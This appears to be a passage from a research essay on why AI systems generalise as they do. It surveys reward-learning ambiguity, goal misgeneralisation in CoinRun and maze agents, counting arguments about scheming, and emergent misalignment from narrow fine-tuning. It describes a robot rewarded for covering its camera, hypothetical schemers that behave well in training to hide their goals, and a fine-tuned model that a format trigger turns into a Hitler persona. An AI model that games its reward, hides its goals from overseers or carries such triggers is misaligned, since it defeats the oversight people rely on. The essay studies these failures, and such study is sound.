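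Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of the offers is part of $\pi$, but the intended pair must also specify what each person would have offered without the error. People's judgements about such things vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim about complexity as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of the intended pair.

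Their proof assumes a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short to write. In a contrived language, the intended pair could be the shortest. Measuring simplicity relative to a stock of information, as Ebtekar and colleagues do, wouldn't solve the problem either. Whatever the stock contains, the absurd pairs are only a few lines longer than $\pi$, so the intended pair could at best tie with them.

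### Assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or rationality, and that it cannot get these assumptions from observation. They argue that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

Researchers have tried several assumptions of this kind. Boltzmann rationality treats errors as random, which goes wrong when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. Under this assumption, someone who puts off a dentist's appointment every week looks like someone who doesn't want healthy teeth. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman instead modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Others have tried to learn the planner from data, starting from one that makes only random errors.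 Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues, who learned the planner and the reward in separate steps, had significant practical difficulties.

Another proposal treats apparent biases as the best use of limited thinking time in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. They are more sympathetic to examining how a person reaches a decision. If we could read Alice's reasoning as a program, we might see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. We would still have to interpret what each part of the program referred to.

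Some of these assumptions have to be more accurate than others. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned with the Boltzmann model still ranks policies correctly when the value of $\beta$ is wrong. The learned reward also identifies the right optimal policies if the demonstrator always takes the best actions more often than the others, even if the rest of its errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. But a slightly wrong discount, or a slightly wrong model of what actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the reward. This is a practical concern because most methods assume a constant discount, and people don't seem to discount the future that way.

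These results are again worst cases. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors, but more accurate models reduced them. They also acknowledge that their negative result about small changes to the demonstrator's policy relies on rewards close to zero everywhere, which real people are unlikely to have.

I think Armstrong and Mindermann's argument decisively rules out inferring preferences from behaviour alone, but it doesn't rule out inferring them with the help of modest assumptions. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose the better response more often than the worse one. The opposite reward would fit the same comparisons if people preferred worse responses, but nobody takes that possibility seriously. The assumption is less convincing where people make systematic mistakes. If they regularly prefer a confident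 wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn to value confidence above accuracy.

### A cleaning robot

Even with the right model of human choice, the training data may not distinguish between two features. Suppose a cleaning robot receives the reward

$$r = a \cdot (\text{dirt removed}) + b \cdot (\text{dirt the camera no longer sees})$$

and has to learn $a$ and $b$ from people's comparisons of its cleaning runs. During training the camera has a clear view, so dirt disappears from view exactly when the robot removes it. A run that removes 5 units of dirt scores $5(a+b)$, and one that removes 3 scores $3(a+b)$. The comparisons can therefore determine only the sum. If that sum is 1, then $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and even $(-1, 2)$ all fit equally well.

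These rewards differ once something covers the camera. Suppose there are 10 units of dirt in view and the robot has time to remove 4. If it simply cleans, it scores 4. If it first drops a cloth over the camera, all 10 units disappear from view at once, and each unit it then removes earns only $a$. Its total is

$$10b + 4a = 4 + 6b$$

so covering the camera pays whenever $b$ is greater than zero.

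The learner's inductive bias determines $b$. If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, it changes them by the same amount at every step, because the two features are equal in every example, and it ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$. With these weights, the robot's score rises from 4 to 7 if it covers the camera first. Now suppose a programmer records the camera's feature in tenths of a unit, so that its numbers are ten times larger. Gradient descent then ends at about $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.99$ in the original units, so the change of units alone makes the learned reward depend almost entirely on what the camera sees.

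More training runs with a clear camera would not change this. Comparing two runs that both remove 4 units, one with the camera covered, would help because their scores differ by $6b$. Someone who cares only about dirt would choose each run half the time, which fits the Bradley-Terry formula only if $b = 0$.

### Linear rewards over named features

The cleaning robot's reward is linear, a weighted sum of features the designer named. A linear reward has few weights, so it takes few examples to learn, and people can read it. An engineer who saw $b = 0.99$ might well have asked what would happen if something covered the camera. However, a linear reward can't express anything that depends on a feature missing from the list. If the designer had listed only what the camera sees, no choice of weights would have given the intended reward.

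*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) gives an example of a missing feature. A robot carrying a coffee mug has a reward function with only one feature, the robot's distance from the table. When a person pushes the robot closer to the table, it learns roughly the right weight. But when the person pushes it to keep the mug upright, the robot can interpret the push only as a correction to its distance, so it learns the wrong weights and its movements oscillate.

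The proposed remedy estimates $\beta$ from each push instead of fixing it in advance. If no weights explain a push well, the estimate is low, and the robot learns little from that push. This greatly reduced unintended learning, but the robot still did not learn to keep the mug upright, because none of its candidate rewards depended on the mug's angle.

A missing feature can matter a great deal once a capable system optimises the reward. Skalse and Abate cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that includes only some of the relevant features can lead to an outcome that is arbitrarily bad according to the full reward.

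### Explicit and implicit reward models

A neural reward model doesn't need a list of features. It usually starts as a pretrained language model, which converts a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation $h_{x,y}$. An explicit reward model multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}$$

The reward is again a weighted sum of features, but the network supplies the features, and training usually adjusts the network as well. Such a model can express far more than a hand-written list of features can, but its features are harder to interpret.

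An implicit reward model has no separate weights $u$. Its reward is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the language model now gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the probability it gave before this training, and $\beta$ is a fixed number. Developers train this kind of model when they use direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a chatbot directly on comparisons.

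Explicit and implicit reward models can use the same language model, comparisons and loss, yet earlier studies had found that implicit models tend to rank new responses less accurately. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced this to how a single training step changes each model's rewards. If the hidden representations stay fixed, the step raises an explicit model's reward for any new response whose representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Representations reflect meaning, so the reward for a paraphrase of the chosen response usually rises too. An implicit model's reward depends on the exact words, so its reward for a paraphrase can fall. For example, training that makes "Yes" more probable as the first word may make "Certainly" less probable there.

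To test this, the researchers trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still made no errors, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had taught them to rank the paraphrases backwards.

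The results on realistic data are more mixed. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. This is how often they ranked pairs correctly, on average:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
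| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models generalised better to new wording, but not to new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit models were clearly better at judging mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not settle why. An overseer therefore can't tell which kind is more reliable without knowing how the new inputs will differ from the training inputs.

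Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. The test task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit models picked out the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit ones, but generated no correct routes.

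### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Pretraining also affects which of the possible rewards a neural reward model learns. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each reward model's score for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary.

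The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "love". Psychologists call these two groups of values agency and communion. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

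The difference was already present in the pretrained models. Christian and colleagues used a version of the implicit reward formula to calculate the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" nearly lowest. They repeated this for 21 pairs of models of different sizes, and "Freedom" outscored "Love" in every pair.

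They then trained their own reward models from one small Gemma model and one small Llama model, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stayed there. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and one based on Qwen, a third family. Two reward models by other researchers still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons. This may be because their training method deliberately preserved some of the language model's original abilities.

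This resembles a Bayesian learner whose prior still matters after a moderate amount of data. All ten reward models were among the leaders on a standard test of how well they rank responses, so their good scores did not reveal the difference in values. The evidence is limited mainly to scores for one-word answers. Christian and colleagues infer from those scores that chatbots trained on the reward models would also differ, which is plausible but needs a direct test.

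### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same comparisons. If their scores for some behaviour differ, the data probably don't determine its value, and developers can collect more comparisons or use the lowest score. Suppose one model of the cleaning robot's reward has the weights $(1, 0)$ and another has $(0, 1)$. If the robot covers the camera and removes nothing, the first model gives it a score of 0 and the second gives it 10. Using the lower score removes the incentive to cover the camera.

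The ensemble gives this warning only if its members start with different gaps between the cleaning robot's two weights. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so the gap stays the same. A model that starts at $(0.4, -0.2)$ ends at $(0.8, 0.2)$. If every model starts close to zero, they all end close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which makes hiding dirt worth about half as much as removing it. The models give similar values because they started with similar weights, and the comparisons provide no evidence for those values.

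Neural reward models built on the same language model may agree for a similar reason. Several Gemma-based models trained with different random seeds would probably all favour communion, since Christian and colleagues found that preference across the whole family. An ensemble that also included Llama-based models would be more likely to reveal the disagreement, but people would still have to decide which values the reward should express.

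## Which goal does a trained agent pursue when several fit its training?

An agent tends to pursue the goal whose features its network learns most easily, and goals from early in training can persist when later training rewards something else. The evidence comes from small agents trained in mazes and video games with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The learners in the previous section had to infer a reward from people's choices, whereas these agents receive the correct reward. But in the training levels, an agent pursuing a different goal may receive as much reward as one pursuing the intended goal.

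### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

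This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal outside training that only coincided with the intended one during training. An agent that fell into the lava on a new level would instead show a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

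Their formal definition also has to settle when an agent is pursuing a goal at all. It compares two ways of predicting the agent's path $x$ through a level:

$$P_{\text{agent}}(x) = \sum_R P(x \mid R)\,P(R), \qquad P_{\text{device}}(x) = \sum_d P(x \mid d)\,P(d)$$

One formula for the probability of an agent's paths averages over rewards $R$ that the agent might be pursuing, and a second averages over fixed mechanisms $d$ that pursue no reward. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and the first formula gives its paths a higher probability, on average, than the second.

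Success rates can hide the problem, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

It is also hard to say exactly which goal the agent learned. Its behaviour fit both "move right" and "go to the tall wall at the end", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right". The agent's actor, which chooses its moves, had learned a direction, but its critic, which estimates how much reward is coming, had learned to value a location.

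In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved performance, but agents that relied on their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake. Their tests suggest that the internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, a misplaced coin gives the agent no sign that anything is unusual.

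### Why the wrong goal can win

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that work in new settings, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Because both conditions are common, Langosco and colleagues expect the goal an agent learns to depend mostly on inductive bias. Training may favour a substitute goal because it depends on features that the network learns more easily, or because it provides more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

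One of their mazes contained keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

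More varied training often helps. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent went for coins anywhere in the level. But in a maze where agents had to find a piece of cheese near the top right corner, they kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks, and these experiments don't show how to predict it.

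### Preferences of 298 maze agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 298 agents to move around 8-by-8 mazes, which the agents saw as images. Each maze contained a goal object, which was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Each agent spent 3 million steps learning to reach one object, such as a red cross. Many agents then had a second stage of the same length, usually with a different goal, and some mazes also contained a distractor object that earned nothing.

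None of this training determines what an agent should do in a maze with a black cross and a red ring. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. The pairs included one colour and two shapes that had never been goals. They ran 100 mazes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if it reached either.

The agents' choices were mostly coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and predicted the probability of choosing A over B as $\sigma(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))$, the same formula that reward models use for human comparisons. No set of scores could describe an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

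Shape usually outweighed colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses of other colours to other red objects. Diamonds were an exception. An agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage, though neither feature was rewarded in that stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. It already valued red, which was enough to lead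 it to the new goal.

### Training as projection

Brown and Young's model, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces each agent's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, $w$. An object is a list $\phi$ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each of the others, out of four colours and six shapes. Its value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $S$ is a ten-by-ten table of saliences, which describes how strongly each feature affects learning. An agent alone with the object reaches it with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

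The model simulates each training stage by adjusting $w$ in small steps to make the agent more likely to reach the goal. A further term, whose size is $\tau$, rewards some randomness and stops the value from growing for ever. If there is no distractor, every step changes $w$ in the direction $S^T\phi$, and the changes stop when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The result of a whole stage is therefore

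$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^T\phi \rVert^2}\, S^T\phi$$

The lists $w$ that give the goal a value of $1/\tau$ form a flat surface, and training projects $w$ onto it, meaning it moves $w$ to the nearest point on the surface. This changes $w$ only as much as needed to reach the surface, so the agent keeps much of what it learned earlier.

Suppose colours have a salience of 1 and shapes a salience of 2, features don't affect each other, $w$ starts at zero, and we choose units in which $1/\tau = 1$. For a red cross, $S^T\phi$ has a 1 for red and a 2 for cross, so its squared length is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. Training sets the number for red to 1/5 and the number for cross to 2/5. To find the values, we multiply by the saliences again, which gives 1/5 for red and 4/5 for cross. The agent then values a black cross 4/5 as much as a red cross, and a red ring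 1/5 as much. Doubling the salience quadruples the effect because salience determines both how fast a number grows and how much it then affects behaviour.

If this agent next trains on red rings, a red ring starts with a value of 0.2 and has to gain 0.8. The same calculation divides the gain between red, which rises from 0.2 to 0.36, and ring, which rises from 0 to 0.64. Cross keeps its value of 0.8. A red cross is now worth 1.16 and a red ring only 1, so the agent would prefer its old goal to the one its latest training rewarded. An agent trained only on red rings would value red at 0.2 and ring at 0.8. So the simplified model reproduces how early goals persist, how a shared feature grows stronger and how a new one is weakened.

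The real model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents: $\tau$, one starting value for $w$, and the 55 entries of $S$ that may differ from zero. Brown and Young fitted them to the agents' observed choices. The fitted strengths, which correspond to the squared saliences in the example, were 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Red is stronger than diamond, which accounts for the exception the researchers had seen. The table $S$ also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. For instance, training on crosses makes rings somewhat less attractive.

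The researchers compared this model with simpler ones. Their measure of error, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero for a model that predicts every frequency exactly.

| Model | Fitted and tested on all agents | Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
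| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The right-hand column is more impressive because the model predicted the behaviour of agents with two stages of training without data from any of them. Predictions based only on the last stage are much worse, so an overseer also needs to know the agent's earlier history. Fitting feature values directly to each agent's own choices, which takes 2,980 numbers, would reduce the error on all agents only to 0.125.

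### How far the maze results reach

The version that ignores the order of the stages does almost as well as the full model. Order does matter when two goals share a feature, but it accounts for little of the total variation, and Brown and Young accept that their model may not yet capture the effects of order properly. The experiments therefore show clearly that earlier goals matter, but provide weaker evidence for the projection account of how those goals matter.

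The preference for shape may be specific to that setting, since all the agents had the same convolutional architecture and learned mazes with the same training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues had trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring the goal's colour over its shape.

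Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated that result by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the image's colour channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that looked for green would find the yellow gem and miss the red line. They also found that changing only the random seed and retraining could alter an agent's preference.

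This matters for Brown and Young's study, which used one seed per agent. They reply that their many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. That is reasonable for a pattern averaged over dozens of agents, such as the strength of crosses. It is less reassuring for an overseer who has to predict one agent's behaviour, since the same history with another seed might have produced a different preference.

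The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This suits coloured shapes, but a language model's goals may not break down into separate features that can be added up, and it isn't obvious which features to list.

### Counting possible schemers

The CoinRun agent's mistake shows up as soon as someone moves the coin. Scheming would be much harder to detect, because a scheming system behaves well in training to protect a hidden goal. It might reason that its developers would retrain it if it misbehaved, and so behave well until they no longer could. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) traces the modern version of this idea to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which describes systems that search for options that score well on an internally represented objective. That objective need not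 match the reward used in training.

Some researchers have tried to use inductive bias alone to estimate how likely scheming is. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* sets out a counting argument. A system that earns high reward without scheming must have a fairly specific goal, close to what the training rewards. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would serve nearly all such goals. Among systems that earn high reward, there are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

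Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, in which he argues only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. He concedes that this is "not especially principled". A related argument is based on simplicity. Because a schemer's goal can be anything, it can be very simple, while a non-schemer's goal has to include the details of what its developers want. If training favours simple networks, it may favour schemers.

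Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise, since almost all the functions that fit a training set give wrong outputs for most other inputs. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The counting argument implies that the network should fail on new problems, but it succeeded.

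Networks can also represent the bad functions, so inability does not explain why ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored about as well as a coin toss on new data. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised well, which means ordinary training avoided many bad solutions that were nearby.

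They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing is known to favour one. A falling die can have any orientation in the air but almost never comes to rest on a corner, so treating every orientation as equally likely would mispredict how it lands. Without the principle, they see little reason to expect scheming, and they put the probability that it emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

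### Counting networks instead of functions

The strongest replies start from the premise that counting functions is a mistake, and count the networks or programs that compute them instead. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory. A general rule for addition takes 100 of them, and the other 900 can be anything, so $2^{900}$ settings implement the rule. Storing the training answers one by one takes 600 bits, which leaves 400 for arbitrary answers elsewhere, so only $2^{400}$ settings do that. Counting this way predicts that the program will generalise, and fits the preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured in random networks.

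In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that the counting and simplicity arguments are the same argument. A simpler specification fixes fewer bits of a program, so more programs satisfy it. For example, "the goal is helpfulness" fixes the last word, while "the goal is" can be followed by whatever happens to be in memory, and most of what could be there is not helpfulness.

Whether this favours schemers depends on how many extra bits scheming requires. Suppose it takes 50 bits to specify the intended goal, and a schemer can put anything in those bits but needs $m$ more to implement deception. The ratio of schemers to non-schemers is then $2^{50-m}$. This is about a million to one if $m$ is 30, and about one to a million if $m$ is 70. A modest error in either bit count can reverse the conclusion, and nobody knows either count for a real network.

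Byrnes answers that a very capable system will already be able to plan and deceive, so $m$ may be small. He accepts that deception also takes extra computation each time the system acts, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story. This would make scheming less likely if training favours fast computations, though he suspects the effect could be tiny. He also agrees that the counting argument gives almost no evidence if systems cannot yet understand their situation well enough to scheme, and says the CoinRun agents were far from being able to.

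Another commenter on the essay used CoinRun to defend part of Belrose and Pope's case. Many bizarre goals would have fitted the training levels in which 2% of the coins were in random places, yet the agents learned to go for the coin. So training won't necessarily produce a bad goal just because many goals fit it. This is good evidence about simple agents, but it doesn't transfer easily to scheming. More varied levels helped because an agent that ran to the right earned less reward on them. A successful schemer would earn full reward on those levels too, so training on them would not correct its scheming.

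The same difficulty weakens the comparison with overfitting. A network that has memorised its training data fails on new examples from the same source, while a schemer would do well on them. The success of deep learning is therefore evidence against memorising, but little evidence about whether training produces schemers.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the choice of what to count. It argues that "a random goal" has no definite meaning unless we know how training selects goals, and illustrates this with a paradox named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance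 from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. The answers differ because "random" has no definite meaning until we specify how to draw the chord.

One commenter objected that goals compatible with human survival will be a tiny share of the possibilities in almost any space we choose. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, and thinks it should carry less weight the further it is from how developers actually train systems. That seems fairer than saying counting provides no evidence, but it leaves the probability of scheming almost entirely open.

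### From simple functions to scheming

Belrose and Pope also argue from neural networks' bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could now escape, so they conclude that training disfavours schemers.

Two emails that differ by a single word may lead a language model to represent very different situations internally. If a network already represents whether someone is testing it, behaving differently when tested may be a simple function of that representation, even though it is a complicated function of the text. We can predict little about this case from a preference for smooth functions of the input unless we also know what the network represents. The arguments that simplicity favours schemers have the same weakness, because they depend on a goal being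 short to write in some language, and nobody has shown that a network's weights use that language.

Belrose and Pope have a more basic objection to the idea of hidden goals. They regard a goal as a summary of patterns in behaviour, and doubt that training will produce a separate "goal slot" that could hold any goal. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Where almost every black dot is a fly, both descriptions fit the frog's behaviour, and they think there need be no further fact about which goal is the true one. Even if they are right, an overseer may still need to know what the frog will do when it meets a black dot that isn't a fly.

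Brown and Young made progress on that kind of question without settling what a goal is. They defined preferences by what agents did, chose features that plausibly mattered, and measured the salience of each feature across hundreds of training runs. Nobody has a comparable list of features for scheming, or measurements of how strongly training favours them. The known biases of networks concern properties such as smoothness and description length, and no established theory connects those properties to honesty or deception. Some researchers therefore study such traits directly, by training language models on narrow tasks and measuring how their behaviour changes on other tasks.

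## Why do language models generalise broadly from narrow fine-tuning?

Language models probably generalise broadly because pretraining has already taught them general traits, such as malice, and fine-tuning can strengthen such a trait more easily than it can teach a rule limited to one task. Fine-tuning is a short further round of training on chosen examples. It starts from weights already shaped by an enormous amount of text, so most of the model's inductive bias comes from pretraining. That influence can last through later training, as it did in reward models built on Gemma and Llama, which still differed in their values after training on the same set of about 77,000 comparisons.

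There is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects and that these effects draw on what the model learned in pretraining. It is less clear why the broad solution should be easier to learn than a narrow one.

### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known case in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned language models to answer requests for Python code with insecure code that users had not asked for and were not warned about. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in many other ways.

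Two control datasets help identify the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned on ordinary questions, so the insecure code had this effect only when the users in the training examples had not asked for it.

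Fine-tuning on harmless answers can also cause emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports it after training on insecure code, on examples of cheating on tests, and on a dataset in which the assistant answered questions about art, music and literature with unpopular preferences, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. A matching dataset of popular preferences did not cause it.

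The insecure-code examples fit at least two rules. One is to behave maliciously in general, and another is to write insecure code when asked for Python and otherwise behave as before. Inductive bias determines which one the model learns. Tan and colleagues mention Turner and colleagues' suggestion that the general rule is more "stable", but do not test it.

### Bird names, composers and hidden signals

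Fine-tuning can also change the person or century a model's answers seem to come from. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

Betley and colleagues call such results weird generalisation. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 question-and-answer pairs that matched details of Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer (Wagner), mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. The fine-tuned model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but a question that asked for that format could make it answer as Hitler and give misaligned answers on other subjects. When Dubiński and colleagues asked such models to give their name in that format, 31% of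 the answers contained "Hitler".

Each of the 90 answers, such as liking Wagner, is harmless on its own. But someone who read them all together might guess whose they were, and the model's behaviour changed as if it had made the same guess.

Subliminal learning is harder to explain in this way. Cloud and colleagues use the term for cases where one model passes a trait to another through hidden signals in the data it generates. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) set out the hypothesis that this transfer depends on how close the two models' weights are. If so, transfer should be much more likely between models fine-tuned from the same starting model, because their weights are similar. The relevant prior would then be the weights, regardless of what the text appears to reveal about its author.

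### Pretraining as a prior over characters

Marks and colleagues, on the blog of the AI company Anthropic, offer an account that covers most of the other cases. To predict the next words of novels, speeches and forum arguments, a model has to represent the people who produce them, including their aims and beliefs. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model produces when someone uses a chatbot.

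The persona selection model gives a rule for predicting how fine-tuning will generalise. Training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

Bayes' rule shows how this could work, with some invented numbers. Suppose that before fine-tuning the odds are 1 to 1,000 that the Assistant is malicious rather than well-meaning, and that a malicious character gives unrequested insecure code half the time, while a well-meaning one does so by accident 5% of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.05 = 10, so they are even after three examples and 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice after six. If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both characters might provide it 90% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds by 1, so they stay at 1 to 1,000 however many examples the model sees, which matches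 the control experiment.

The calculation leaves out a character who is malicious only when writing Python. This character would predict the training answers as well as a generally malicious one, so fine-tuning cannot change the odds between them. The account therefore explains emergent misalignment only if pretraining made general malice much more probable. That seems reasonable, since people who sabotage code but are otherwise kind are presumably rare in books and on the internet, but nobody has measured those odds.

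Studies of models' internal activity provide some of the best support for the account. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found a pattern inside GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning had made the model misaligned. The pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the model's behaviour worse, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a pattern that pretraining had already produced.

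Training on plain statements can change a model's behaviour too. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", without showing it any German answers. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. We would expect this if the model learned facts about a character and then played that character.

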